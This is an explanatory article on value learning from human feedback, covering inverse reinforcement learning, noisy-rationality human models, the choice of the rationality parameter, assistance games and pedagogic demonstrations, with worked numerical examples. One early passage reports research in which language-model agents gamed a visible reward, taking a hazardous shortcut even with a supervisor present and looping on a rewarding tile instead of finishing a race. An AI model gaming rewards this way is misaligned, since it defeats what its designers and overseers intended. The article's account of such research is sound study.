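# Learning values from human feedback with an assumed model of the human

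## Why inferring values requires a model of the person

Value learning is a branch of artificial intelligence research in which an AI system or robot, called the learner, infers what people want from what they do, choose or say. The purpose is usually to give the learner its own goals. For example, a household robot might watch how its owner tidies a kitchen, or a chatbot might learn from which of two answers people prefer.

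A learner cannot directly observe what a person wants. To infer what a driver cares about from seeing them brake, it has to assume something about how the driver's wants, knowledge and mistakes combine to produce braking. This assumption is called the human model, and researchers disagree about which one to use and how much damage a wrong one does.

### Written rewards and inferred rewards

Most of this work descends from reinforcement learning, a method in which a system tries actions and shifts towards those that score well. The score comes from a reward function, a rule that represents what somebody values by giving a number to each situation or action. In a game the rule is easy to write, since winning is good and losing is bad. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts games with language models, whose desired behaviour is hard to reduce to a single formula.

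Driving is hard in the same way. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes a car merging onto a congested motorway. A designer might give +1 for an action that brings the car's speed closer to that of the traffic and −1 for one that does the opposite. This leaves out the gaps to the cars in front and behind, so the designer adds terms for those, weighs them against each other, and carries on by trial and error, often with poor results. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, ran eight simple sanity checks on reward functions from past research and found flaws in nearly all of them.

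Capable systems readily earn reward without doing what the designers intended. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested language models in small grid worlds with a visible reward and a hidden score that measured what the designers intended. In one world, all four models took a short route through a hazardous area whether or not a supervisor was present, and GPT-5-mini averaged 28 on the visible reward and 13 on the hidden score. In a boat race, the same model stepped back and forth on one rewarding tile instead of completing laps. The prompts didn't state the goal, so some of this behavior comes from wrong guesses about the rules. But when the researchers told another model to complete laps, its hidden score rose to only about half the maximum. Training smaller models directly on the visible reward widened the gap between the two scores.

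The alternative is to infer the reward function, an idea that goes back to *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998). According to *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Adams, Cody and Beling, 2022), Russell asked which reward function an agent is optimising, given its behaviour over time and in varied circumstances, the information it receives, and a model of its environment. This task is called inverse reinforcement learning. Russell offered no algorithm for it, but Ng and Russell (2000) supplied three in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They also found that a large set of reward functions can fit the same behaviour, a difficulty they called degeneracy.

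Economists had been working on much the same problem since at least the 1980s, studying workers choosing jobs or customers redeeming coupons rather than robots. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that a standard econometric model and a common form of inverse reinforcement learning give the same probability for any given choice. Economists attribute the randomness in people's choices to private shocks that the observer cannot see, while the machine learning version assumes that people place some value on varying their choices. Because the probabilities are the same, no record of choices can be used to determine which explanation is right.

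### States, actions, policies and values

Inverse reinforcement learning usually describes behaviour as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice. At each step the person is in a state, such as a position on the road, and takes an action, such as braking or accelerating, which leads with some probability to a new state. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

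Rewards arrive over time, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 three steps away counts for 0.95³ now, or about 0.86. With γ = 0.5, it counts for 0.125.

The Q-value of an action is the total discounted reward the person can expect after taking it. This depends on what the person does next, so researchers write Q\*(s, a) for the Q-value of action a in state s when every later choice is the best available. An unpleasant action, such as revising for an exam, can have a high Q-value because of what it leads to.

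### The human model in Bayes' rule

The planner is the process by which a person in fact turns a reward function into behaviour, mistakes included. The learner has no access to it. It has only its human model, which states how likely each behaviour would be under each possible reward function. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, shows where the human model enters:

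P(reward | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | reward) × P(reward)

The middle factor is the human model, and the last is the prior, the probability that the learner gave each reward function before it saw anything. For a series of choices, the learner multiplies the probabilities of the separate choices by one another and by the prior, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Ramachandran and Amir developed algorithms for this in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007).

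A learner cannot estimate the middle factor from behaviour alone. A log of behaviour contains states and actions but, as Kang stresses, no rewards, so the learner has no labelled cases from which to count how often people with a given reward function take a given action. A designer cannot leave the factor out either, because that amounts to setting it equal for all reward functions, which leaves the learner with the same probabilities it started with.

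Most algorithms rely on one of three human models, according to Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The simplest is that the person always acts optimally. This gives zero probability to any inferior action, so a single slip can rule out the person's true reward function for good. Noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, is more forgiving:

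P(action a in state s) = exp(β × Q\*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β × Q\*(s, b)), where the sum runs over every available action b

The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better option, from random choice at 0 to near-perfect choice at very large values. In the remaining model, causal entropy maximisation, the person seeks both reward and some unpredictability, which leads to a similar formula.

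All three models describe a person who acts optimally, or optimally with some noise. Skalse and Abate doubt that any simple model could be exactly right, because a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and behavioural psychology. The human model is misspecified when it differs from the person's actual planner.

The human model also has to include what the person knows. Steinhardt and Evans, in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, imagine someone who travels to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes the person has full knowledge will infer that they wanted to go for a walk.

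Learning from comparisons also requires a model of the person. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method for training language models, people compare outputs, a reward model learns from their choices, and training optimises the language model against that reward model. The method still requires an assumption about how a rater's choice depends on the quality of the outputs.

### Copying the person instead

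A designer who distrusts inferences about a person's values can skip the reward function and copy the person's behavior. Imitation learning treats demonstrations as labelled examples, with the state as input and the person's action as the correct output. It requires no assumption about why the person acted that way.

For some purposes, it is enough to match a person's behavior without learning their true reward function. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) estimates a reward function, but only as a tool for finding a policy. Abbeel and Ng showed that this policy performs close to the expert as measured by the expert's own reward function, even if the algorithm never recovers that function. If the system will do the same task in the same setting, and the person does the task well, the true reward function matters little.

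A policy copied from a person's behavior fits the environment in which the person acted. If that environment starts responding differently to actions, the policy can become useless, while the reward function may still apply. For this reason, Ng and Russell regarded the reward function as the most succinct and transferable definition of a task. Adams and colleagues describe an experimental comparison by Piot and co-workers in which copying did better when the reward structure was complicated and the environment stayed fixed, because estimating rewards added error. Inverse reinforcement learning did clearly better when the environment changed or the rewards were simple. The setting in which people acted can also differ greatly from the one in which the system will be used, as in Steinhardt and Evans's example of using records of people driving in the 1930s to improve a self-driving car.

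Copying a person's behaviour also copies their mistakes. A system that imitates someone who keeps forgetting passwords will keep resetting passwords. To do better than the person, the system has to decide which actions served the person's goals and which were mistakes, and it cannot do that without a model of the person.

Skalse and Abate prove that, under the standard human models, the ambiguity in an inferred reward function does no harm as long as the system stays in the environment where it learned. They find no such guarantee for new environments. This complicates the argument from transfer, because use in new environments is the main reason for wanting a reward function.

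### A worked example

Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between a waypoint worth 1 now and a goal worth θ three steps later. The learner knows that θ is either 2 or 0.5 and initially considers the two values equally likely. It correctly assumes that the person is noisily rational with β = 2. The person has a discount factor of 0.5 and takes the waypoint three times in a row.

The waypoint has a Q-value of 1 and the goal has a Q-value of γ³θ. With two options the formula for noisy rationality reduces to

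P(waypoint) = 1 / (1 + exp(2 × (γ³θ − 1)))

Here are the results for a learner that wrongly assumes γ = 0.95 and for one that correctly assumes γ = 0.5.

| | Assumed γ = 0.95 | Assumed γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Q-value of the goal if θ = 2 | 1.715 | 0.250 |
| Q-value of the goal if θ = 0.5 | 0.429 | 0.063 |
| P(waypoint) if θ = 2 | 0.193 | 0.818 |
| P(waypoint) if θ = 0.5 | 0.758 | 0.867 |
| P(three waypoints) if θ = 2 | 0.007 | 0.546 |
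| P(three waypoints) if θ = 0.5 | 0.436 | 0.652 |
| P(θ = 0.5) after three waypoints | 0.984 | 0.544 |

The equal prior odds cancel, so the last row is the probability of three waypoints if θ = 0.5, divided by the sum of that probability and the probability if θ = 2. In the right-hand column this is 0.652 / (0.652 + 0.546).

Someone who discounts this steeply usually takes the waypoint whatever the goal is worth. The three choices therefore give almost no information about θ, and the learner with the correct discount factor stays near 54%. The other learner models the person as patient. A patient person who valued the goal at 2 would take three waypoints in a row less than 1% of the time, so this learner puts about 98% on θ = 0.5, almost entirely because its discount factor is wrong.

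The error can lead the learner to make a worse choice. Suppose the learner becomes able to deliver the goal immediately. The learner with the correct model expects the goal to be worth 0.456 × 2 + 0.544 × 0.5, about 1.18, and delivers it. The learner with the wrong model expects the goal to be worth about 0.52 and delivers the waypoint, which is the worse choice if θ is 2.

The numbers are invented, but this kind of mistake is easy to make. Skalse and Abate (2023) observe in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* that researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and report that none of the standard human models is robust to a wrong discount factor.

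Steinhardt and Evans produced a similar failure in a simulation of procrastination, in which Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last. One learner modeled Alice as optimal apart from random noise. After she had waited six days, it assigned a very high probability to her caring less about finishing the task than about avoiding the work. A second learner, which allowed for Alice giving extra weight to the present, never reached that conclusion. When Alice did the task, the first learner's estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because its model could explain the whole sequence only as heavy noise. That learner never inferred that Alice might care about the task and put it off anyway.

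### Scarce data, ambiguous rewards and wrong models

An inferred reward function can be wrong for several reasons, and the remedies differ.

The learner that assumed γ = 0.5 only needed more data, though a lot of it. If θ is 2, it would need roughly 300 choices, on average, to become 95% sure of that.

A person's values remain ambiguous even with a correct human model and unlimited data. Under noisy rationality, adding 10 to the value of both options does not change the choice probabilities, so a person for whom the waypoint and the goal are now worth 1 and 0.25 behaves exactly like one for whom they are worth 11 and 10.25. The example avoided this problem by telling the learner what the waypoint was worth. Without that information, the reward function is not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not determine it. Arora and Doshi mention the extreme case of a reward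 function that is zero everywhere, which is consistent with any behaviour because no action is better than another. Data from several different environments can sometimes reduce the ambiguity.

If the model of the person is wrong, more data can make the learner more confident in a wrong answer. If θ is actually 2, the person in the example keeps taking the waypoint about 82% of the time, and the learner that assumes γ = 0.95 becomes increasingly certain that θ is 0.5. Checking the learner's predictions may not reveal the error. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A learner that assumes the person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly.

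Theorists disagree about whether to study ambiguity and misspecification separately. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) treats them as independent questions and assumes there is no ambiguity to isolate the effect of a wrong model. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real cases, and they analyse the two together.

### Competing assumptions about people

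Many researchers keep noisy rationality and treat mistakes as random slips. Others hold that people who know a learner is watching act partly to teach, choosing actions that show their goal, as a parent does by tying a shoelace slowly in front of a child. A related view is that people speak cooperatively, choosing words based on what a listener will infer from them. Another group wants to model particular systematic errors, such as Alice's procrastination. Others object to all of these approaches, arguing that behaviour alone can never separate values from mistakes, so any separation comes entirely from the assumptions. The disagreement is partly about how people behave, and partly about whether a slightly wrong human model yields slightly wrong values or badly wrong ones, which wrong assumptions do the least harm, and whether a learner could discover from the data that its human model is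 wrong.

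## The case for assuming noisy rationality

Research on learning rewards uses noisy rationality more than any other model of human feedback, according to *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026). The model makes the probability of a choice proportional to exp(β × value). With two options, only the difference between their values matters:

P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × difference))

| β | Difference of 1 | Difference of 0.1 |
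|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 52% |
| 2 | 88% | 55% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 62% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 73% |

In the noisy rationality model, people make more mistakes when the options are close in value. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* concedes that the model misses a good deal about human decisions, but defends it for this property.

A person with β = 10 and a reward difference of 0.1 behaves exactly like one with β = 1 and a reward difference of 1, because the formula depends only on the product of the two. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same ambiguity in competitive games, where a highly rational player with little at stake looks just like an erratic player with a lot at stake. A learner therefore has to fix either β or the scale of the rewards before it can estimate the other.

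### From choice theory to inverse reinforcement learning

The formula for noisy rationality predates the field. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model of paired comparisons in which each item has a positive score, and the probability that it wins is its score divided by the sum of both scores. R. Duncan Luce's choice rule of 1959 extends this to any number of options. Luce derived it from the axiom that the odds between two options do not depend on which others are available. Setting each score to exp(β × value) gives noisy rationality.

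Economists call the rule the multinomial logit model, and *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024) describes its use in economics as extensive. Kang's proof of equivalence requires the private shocks in the economists' version to follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution.

Ramachandran and Amir brought the rule into inverse reinforcement learning by applying it to each action separately, with Q-values as the values. Their β represents the learner's confidence in the expert's ability to choose well. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) applied the rule to whole routes. Many probability distributions over routes would match the average features of the observed driving, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the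 most spread-out one, because it adds no preference beyond those needed to match the features. In that distribution, a route's probability is proportional to exp(reward).

The two versions can assign different probabilities to the same route. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch. The whole-route version gives each a probability of one third. The step-by-step version gives 50% to the route that branches off at once and 25% to each of the others. Ziebart and colleagues considered the step-by-step result a defect because it makes a route's probability depend on how many forks lie along it.

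They tested their version on over 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Given the start and destination of a new trip, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one on average, compared with 77.3% for the step-by-step version and 72.4% for a model that always picks the fastest route. These are modest gains in predicting routes. Nobody knew the drivers' true reward functions, so the test could not show whether the model had correctly inferred their preferences about turns and road types.

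### A person who settles for good enough

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, justify the formula differently. They start from Herbert Simon's idea that people "satisfice": they take an option above some threshold instead of searching for the best one. Jeon and colleagues turn this into a condition on averages. The person's expected reward falls short of the best available reward by a fixed amount ε:

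Σ P(c) × r(c) = max r − ε, where the sum runs over every option c

Many patterns of choice meet this condition. Suppose three options are worth 1, 0.5 and 0, and ε is 0.25, so the average has to be 0.75. A person could meet it by splitting their choices evenly between the first two options, or by taking the best option 75% of the time and the worst 25%. Each pattern adds a detail that the condition leaves open, such as that the person never takes the worst option. The principle of maximum entropy is to pick the most spread-out distribution that meets the condition, because it adds the least.

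Finding it is a standard exercise. Maximise the entropy, −Σ P(c) ln P(c), while holding the average at its required value and making the probabilities sum to 1. Attach a multiplier β to the first constraint and μ to the second, and set the derivative with respect to each P(c) to zero:

−ln P(c) − 1 + β × r(c) + μ = 0

So ln P(c) equals β × r(c) plus a constant, which makes P(c) proportional to exp(β × r(c)). In the example, β is about 1.67, and the probabilities are 61.6%, 26.8% and 11.6%. A larger shortfall gives a smaller β, and β goes to infinity as the shortfall approaches zero. β is 0 if the person does only as well as random choice, and negative if they do worse.

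Jeon and colleagues conclude that satisficing and noisy rationality are equivalent, which seems too strong. Simon's satisficer never takes an option below the threshold, whereas the formula gives every option some probability. Maximum entropy is also a rule for what to assume when one knows only the average shortfall. It provides no evidence about how people go wrong, and a designer who knows that someone's mistakes tend in one direction would get a different formula from the same principle.

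### One model for many kinds of feedback

The derivation works for any set of options, and Jeon and colleagues use this to bring very different kinds of feedback under one scheme, which they call reward-rational choice. The designer first specifies the choice set, the options that the person is taken to have been choosing among. The second ingredient is a grounding function, which maps each option to robot behaviour. It is necessary because a reward function scores what the robot does and cannot directly score a shove or the press of a button. The formula then applies unchanged:

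P(c) ∝ exp(β × reward of the behaviour that c maps to)

| Feedback | Choice set | Behaviour that each option maps to |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every path the person could have shown | The path itself |
| Comparison | The two paths on offer | The path itself |
| Correction, by pushing the robot's arm | Every push the person could have given | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly through the new position |
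| Off switch | Press it, or do nothing | If pressed, the path so far and then standing still; otherwise, the whole planned path |

Jeon and colleagues illustrate demonstrations, comparisons and corrections with a robot that has to cross a room with a rug in it. If a person prefers a path around the rug to a path over it, the learner can rule out reward functions that favour the rug. It learns nothing about the goal from this comparison, because both paths end there. It does learn about the goal from a demonstration, because the person could have shown a path that ended somewhere else. A correction provides information about the rug but not the goal, because pushing the robot partway along its path doesn't change where the path ends.

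The off switch shows why the unchosen option matters. Suppose that standing still is worth 0, and the learner considers two reward functions equally likely. Carrying on is worth 1 under the first and −3 under the second, perhaps because the robot is about to break something. With β = 1, the person would press the switch 27% of the time in the first case and 95% of the time in the second. A press therefore raises the learner's probability for the second reward function from 50% to 78%, and the learner can use this to avoid similar accidents later.

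The learner can combine different kinds of feedback the same way it combines a series of choices, with a separate β for each kind if necessary. This assumes that the pieces of feedback are independent given the reward function. The assumption fails when the person can choose which kind of feedback to give, because pressing the off switch when a push was possible suggests that a push would not have been enough. Jeon and colleagues model the selection of a kind of feedback as a further choice. In a simulated grid with lava, a learner that considered which feedback the person had passed over ruled out more reward functions than one that ignored this.

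The scheme also covers spoken instructions, praise and punishment, a designer's draft of a reward function, and even the state of a room before the robot arrives, since shoes are lined up by the door because somebody wanted them that way. Among later papers, *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) expresses six kinds of feedback in this form, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses it for demonstrations, comparisons and corrections.

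This breadth is a large part of the case for noisy rationality. Someone who invents a new kind of feedback has to specify only a choice set and a grounding function, and the rest of the mathematics stays the same. In practice, though, *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) objects that a demonstration has a huge and possibly infinite choice set, so algorithms have to approximate the formula. The designer can also get the choice set wrong. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that with a misspecified human model, a robot could end up with a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

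### Choosing β

The rest of the case depends on β, which controls how much weight the learner gives to each human choice. A single number cannot describe a bias, but defenders of noisy rationality hope that controlling this weight is enough to limit the damage from biases that nobody has identified.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. Earlier researchers had usually left β at 1 or picked a value by rule of thumb, and used it for every kind of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues instead fitted β to data. Their simulations used 10-by-10 grids of coloured tiles with a goal in one corner. A reward function gave a value to each of four colours, and the learner considered 1,000 candidate functions.

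Each simulation began with a calibration phase, in which the simulated person gave five pieces of feedback on each of four reward functions that the learner knew. The learner then found the β that made this feedback most probable. Knowing the rewards also removed the ambiguity between β and the scale of the rewards. The person then gave five pieces of feedback on a reward function the learner didn't know. Ghosal and colleagues compared a learner that used the fitted β with one that used a default β of 1 and one that had a perfect model of the person. They measured regret, which is 0 if acting on the inferred reward function works as well as acting on the true one, and 1 if it works no better than acting at random.

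When the simulated person was noisily rational, fitting β worked about as well as knowing it, whether the feedback was demonstrations, comparisons or emergency stops. Using the default β worked much worse when the person was noisier than that value implied. When the person was more reliable than it implied, regret barely changed, but the estimates of the reward values became less accurate.

#### Why overestimating β does more harm

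When β is high, slips are nearly impossible under the model, so when one occurs the learner favours a reward function under which the choice was not a mistake. Suppose a learner is deciding whether a person values A over B by 1 point or is indifferent between them. Each choice of A raises the odds of the 1-point preference by some factor, and each choice of B lowers them.

| Assumed β | Factor from choosing A | Factor from choosing B | Choices of A needed to cancel one B |
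|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.24 | 1.32 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 1.46 | 1.86 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.76 | 4.19 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1.99 | 74.7 | 6.3 |

A choice of A can at most double the odds that the person prefers A, because an indifferent person would pick A half the time anyway, but there is no limit to how much a choice of B can lower those odds. If the person does prefer A and their true β is 1, they will choose A about 2.7 times for every B. A learner that assumes β = 5 would need to see more than about 6.3 choices of A for every B to favor the right answer, so it becomes more and more certain that the person is indifferent. This happens with any assumed β above about 2.2. A learner that assumes 0.5 still reaches the right answer, though it gathers evidence about a quarter more slowly than one with the correct β.

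Ghosal and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a person's choice is worse than the best one by some gap, its probability under the true reward function is at most exp(−β × gap), so it shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. Their proof of a second claim leaves out the denominator of the formula, and the claim is false in general. It states that, for a person who never errs, the true reward function is a best explanation whatever β the learner assumes. But if someone picks an option worth 1 over options worth 0.9 and 0, a reward function with values 1, 0 and 0 makes the pick more probable at β = 1 than the true one does (58% rather than 44%). The simulation results do not depend on this claim.

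*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a different algorithm and similarly concludes that slightly underestimating the person's rationality is better than overestimating it. With little data, a deliberate underestimate even worked better than the true value.

#### Biased people and real people

Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases. Some were short-sighted, some cared mainly about the most intense moment of an experience, and some were too optimistic or pessimistic about outcomes. With demonstrations, fitting β reduced regret for the first two biases but did not reduce it for optimism. With a mixture of short-sightedness and attention to extremes, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with a fitted β, and 0.05 with the correct model of the biases. Much of the benefit seems to come from not overestimating β. For short-sighted demonstrators,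 lowering the default from 1 to 0.5 closed some of the gap, and raising it to 5 widened it. Fitting β also helped with short-sighted people's comparisons, but made little difference with their emergency stops.

In a small user study, seven people aged 21 to 58 received five reward functions and gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each. Demonstrating was difficult because they steered with slippery controls at six steps per second, but they could take as long as they liked over comparisons. The researchers fitted β on four of the reward functions and tested on the fifth, giving 35 trials in total. Fitting β gave better results than the default for demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. It improved results most clearly when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001).

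These results support fitting β, but they provide less evidence about bias than the simulations do. The controls were designed to make demonstrations hard, and many of the resulting errors were probably slips of the kind noisy rationality already describes. All 35 trials came from seven people, so the p-values may be too small. Calibration also depended on telling people what to want, which Ghosal and colleagues admit may be difficult elsewhere.

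The value of β also affects which questions a learner should ask. Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were most useful at the start and comparisons were most useful later, for fine-tuning, but their experiment assumed that people made no mistakes. Ghosal and colleagues found that when a person is unreliable, comparisons are more informative than demonstrations, even if the person is equally unreliable at both. Someone who picks almost at random from every possible path will often demonstrate one that reveals little, while a well-chosen comparison limits them to two informative options.

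Other researchers no longer treat β as a single constant. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) learns β together with the reward and lets it vary with context. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) adjusts β to offset raters' cognitive biases.

### Options that are nearly the same

In 1960, the economist Gerard Debreu identified what Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) call the main shortcoming of Luce's axiom, which is how it treats duplicate options. Suppose a person can reach a goal by a path on the left or an equally good path on the right. Noisy rationality gives each a probability of 50%. If we add two more paths on the right that are almost identical to the first, the formula gives all four paths 25%. The probability of going left has halved, although the person has gained no real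 alternative.

This matters in robotics because almost any movement has countless near-copies. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) proposes dividing each path's exp(reward) by a measure of how many other paths resemble it. In the example, each path on the right then has a third of the weight of the path on the left, and the probability of going left returns to 50%.

They checked this with 80 people recruited online, three of whom failed an attention test. One group chose between a left path and a right path of equal length, and 47.5% went left. A second group, of 37 people, saw three similar paths on the right, and 41% went left. Based on the first group's choices, noisy rationality predicts 23% for the second group and the repaired model predicts 47.5%. Only the first prediction differs significantly from what people did. A group of 37 is too small to show that the repaired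 model is right, but the result is decent evidence that noisy rationality fails in this setting.

The same flaw distorts inference. The learner learns too little from a demonstration that resembles many other good paths, because the formula spreads the probability over all of them, and too much from one that resembles few. The weight of a demonstration then depends partly on the layout of the room, which has nothing to do with the person's values. The flaw also casts doubt on Ziebart and colleagues' complaint about the step-by-step version. If people see the two routes that share a first stretch as practically the same, probabilities of 25%, 25% and 50% are about what the repair would give.

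The repair does not always make the learner's conclusions more consistent. Bobu and colleagues had twelve people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, and checked whether the learner reached similar conclusions from different samples of alternative paths. In a task where people kept the mug away from a laptop, the repaired model was more consistent when it learned from one person's demonstration with samples of up to 100 paths, but the difference disappeared with larger samples. When the researchers pooled all twelve demonstrations, the plain formula was more consistent. The repair also requires a list of the features that make paths seem similar to people, and a designer could get that list wrong. Still, the repair is built on the exponential of the reward, so someone who favours noisy rationality can accept it as an amendment.

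### Errors that repeat

Random errors average out over many choices. If someone picks the better of two options 73% of the time, a thousand choices leave little doubt about which one they prefer. But if they misjudge the options in the same way every time, that much data can support the wrong answer just as strongly.

Fitting β helps with this only up to a point, as the earlier example of the waypoint and the goal shows. In that example, a learner that wrongly assumed the person was patient assigned 98% probability to the goal being worth only 0.5. Suppose this learner first calibrates β by watching the person make the same number of choices with a goal known to be worth 2 as with one known to be worth 0.5. The person takes the waypoint 82% of the time in the first case and 87% in the second. A patient person would usually go for the goal worth 2, so the learner treats most of the first set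 of choices as mistakes. The value of β that best fits both sets together is 0.

Fitting β has made the learner treat the person's choices as random, so it discards the evidence in them and stays at 50% however long it watches. This is much better than being 98% sure for no good reason, but a learner with the correct model would eventually work out what the goal is worth.

Ghosal and colleagues found related limits when they calculated what would happen with unlimited data. For extremely optimistic or pessimistic people, no reward function made noisy rationality a good fit to the behaviour. For extremely short-sighted people, with a discount factor of 0.1, it fit about equally well with all the reward functions they sampled, and the fit was close, so the learner could not tell which was right.

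## The case for treating people as teachers

Someone who knows that a learner will act on what it infers has a reason to make their goal easy to see. Noisy rationality doesn't account for this, because under it a person behaves the same way whether or not a learner is watching.

*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of cooking a chicken. A cook who only wants dinner works as efficiently as possible without contaminating other food. This cook is a literal person, someone who acts to achieve the goal without regard to what an observer learns. A cook who is teaching a novice might make sure the novice sees them washing their hands thoroughly, to signal that raw chicken must not touch the other ingredients. This cook is a pedagogic person, someone who chooses actions partly to show what the goal is.

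A literal learner assumes the person is literal, while a pragmatic learner assumes the person is pedagogic or cooperative. The pragmatic learner therefore also considers why the person chose this action over others that would have served the goal equally well. If its assumption is right, it can learn more than a literal learner from the same behaviour.

### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive teaching from a goal that the person and the robot share. They see two problems with having a robot watch a person, infer their reward function and adopt it. First, a robot that watched someone make their morning coffee would learn to want coffee itself, when it should want the person to have coffee. Second, making coffee efficiently while the robot watches in silence teaches it poorly. The person would teach it better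 by explaining the steps and showing where the spare supplies are, and the robot could ask what a button is for.

Their alternative is the assistance game, a cooperative game between a person and a robot. It consists of:

- a set of states of the world
- a set of actions for the person and another for the robot
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
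- a set of possible reward functions, labelled θ
- starting probabilities for the state and θ, which both players know
- a discount factor γ

Only the person sees the true θ. At each step the players observe the state and each other's actions, and both receive the same reward, which depends on θ. The best pair of policies maximizes the expected discounted reward.

The person has an incentive to teach, even though this definition doesn't require it, because the robot's later actions affect their reward and depend on what the robot has inferred.

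Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. Suppose θ is 0.49. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that sees two staples infers that the person prefers staples and makes 90 more, worth 45.9. If it sees one of each, it infers that the person values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses 0.02 on the person's own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

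Making one of each leads to a total of 51, while making two staples leads to 92 × (1 − θ). The person should therefore make one of each when θ is between 41/92 (about 0.45) and, by symmetry, 51/92 (about 0.55). Someone who ignored the robot would do this only if θ were exactly 0.5. The example shows that acting as an expert is not always best, even when the robot expects an expert. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to break the assumption of expert demonstrations.

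They also ran a simulation with 500 randomly drawn reward functions on a grid. A simulated person steered the robot for the first half of the game, and the robot, which used Ziebart and colleagues' algorithm, then acted alone. In one example, the expert demonstration went straight to the most rewarding area and stayed there, while the instructive one visited both good areas. Across the 500 reward functions, the robot estimated the reward better and lost less reward when it learned from instructive demonstrations. These worked best when the robot assumed a moderate amount of noise in the person's behaviour. If it assumes the behaviour is random, it learns nothing. If it assumes the person is perfect, it predicts the same path for many reward functions, so the person cannot signal which one is right. The simulated person was programmed with the way the robot learned, so the results show what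 good teaching could achieve rather than what people do.

Solving an assistance game is hard because a planner has to consider what the person would do under every possible reward function. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) describes a cooking game in which the person can add bread, meat, tomatoes or nothing at each step. With ten possible recipes, there are 4¹⁰ (more than a million) ways to assign an action to each recipe. Malik and colleagues avoid this search by calculating the person's response to each robot plan directly for each recipe. Their method also drops the original requirement that the person be perfectly rational, and works with a noisily rational one. In its solutions, the person sometimes takes a worse action because it is a clearer signal of what they want.

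### Showing and doing

The game-theoretic argument shows that people would benefit from teaching. Ho and colleagues tested whether they do it. They describe a teacher with this formula:

P(demonstration j | R) = P(R | j)^α / Σ P(R | k)^α, where the sum runs over every possible demonstration k

Here P(R | j) is the probability that a literal learner would assign to the true reward function R after seeing demonstration j. α sets how strongly the teacher favours clear demonstrations. At 0 they choose at random, and at very large values they always choose the clearest one. How clear a demonstration is depends on what else it could mean. For example, 2, 2, 2 and 2, 18, 202 are both examples of even numbers, but a novice who saw the first set might conclude that "even" means "two".

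In the first experiment, people recruited online moved through a small grid with three possible goals. One group earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. The other group's bonus depended on the performance of a partner who saw their moves but didn't know where the goal was. To reach the upper right corner, for example, a person could go up and then right, or right and then up. The second route looks at first like a route to another goal in the lower right corner. Participants had three attempts at each of two goals. Those who were teaching took the more revealing route on an average of 1.82 of the three attempts, compared with 1.05 for the others. The analysis covered 59 people, and the difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

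The second experiment, with 58 people in the analysis, tested more complicated reward functions. The grid had orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each colour was either safe or carried a penalty of 2 points per tile, which gives eight possible reward functions. The researchers told everyone which colours were safe. They also told each participant in one group that an observer would watch the participant's path and apply what it taught them on a different grid, and that the participant would receive the observer's points as a bonus.

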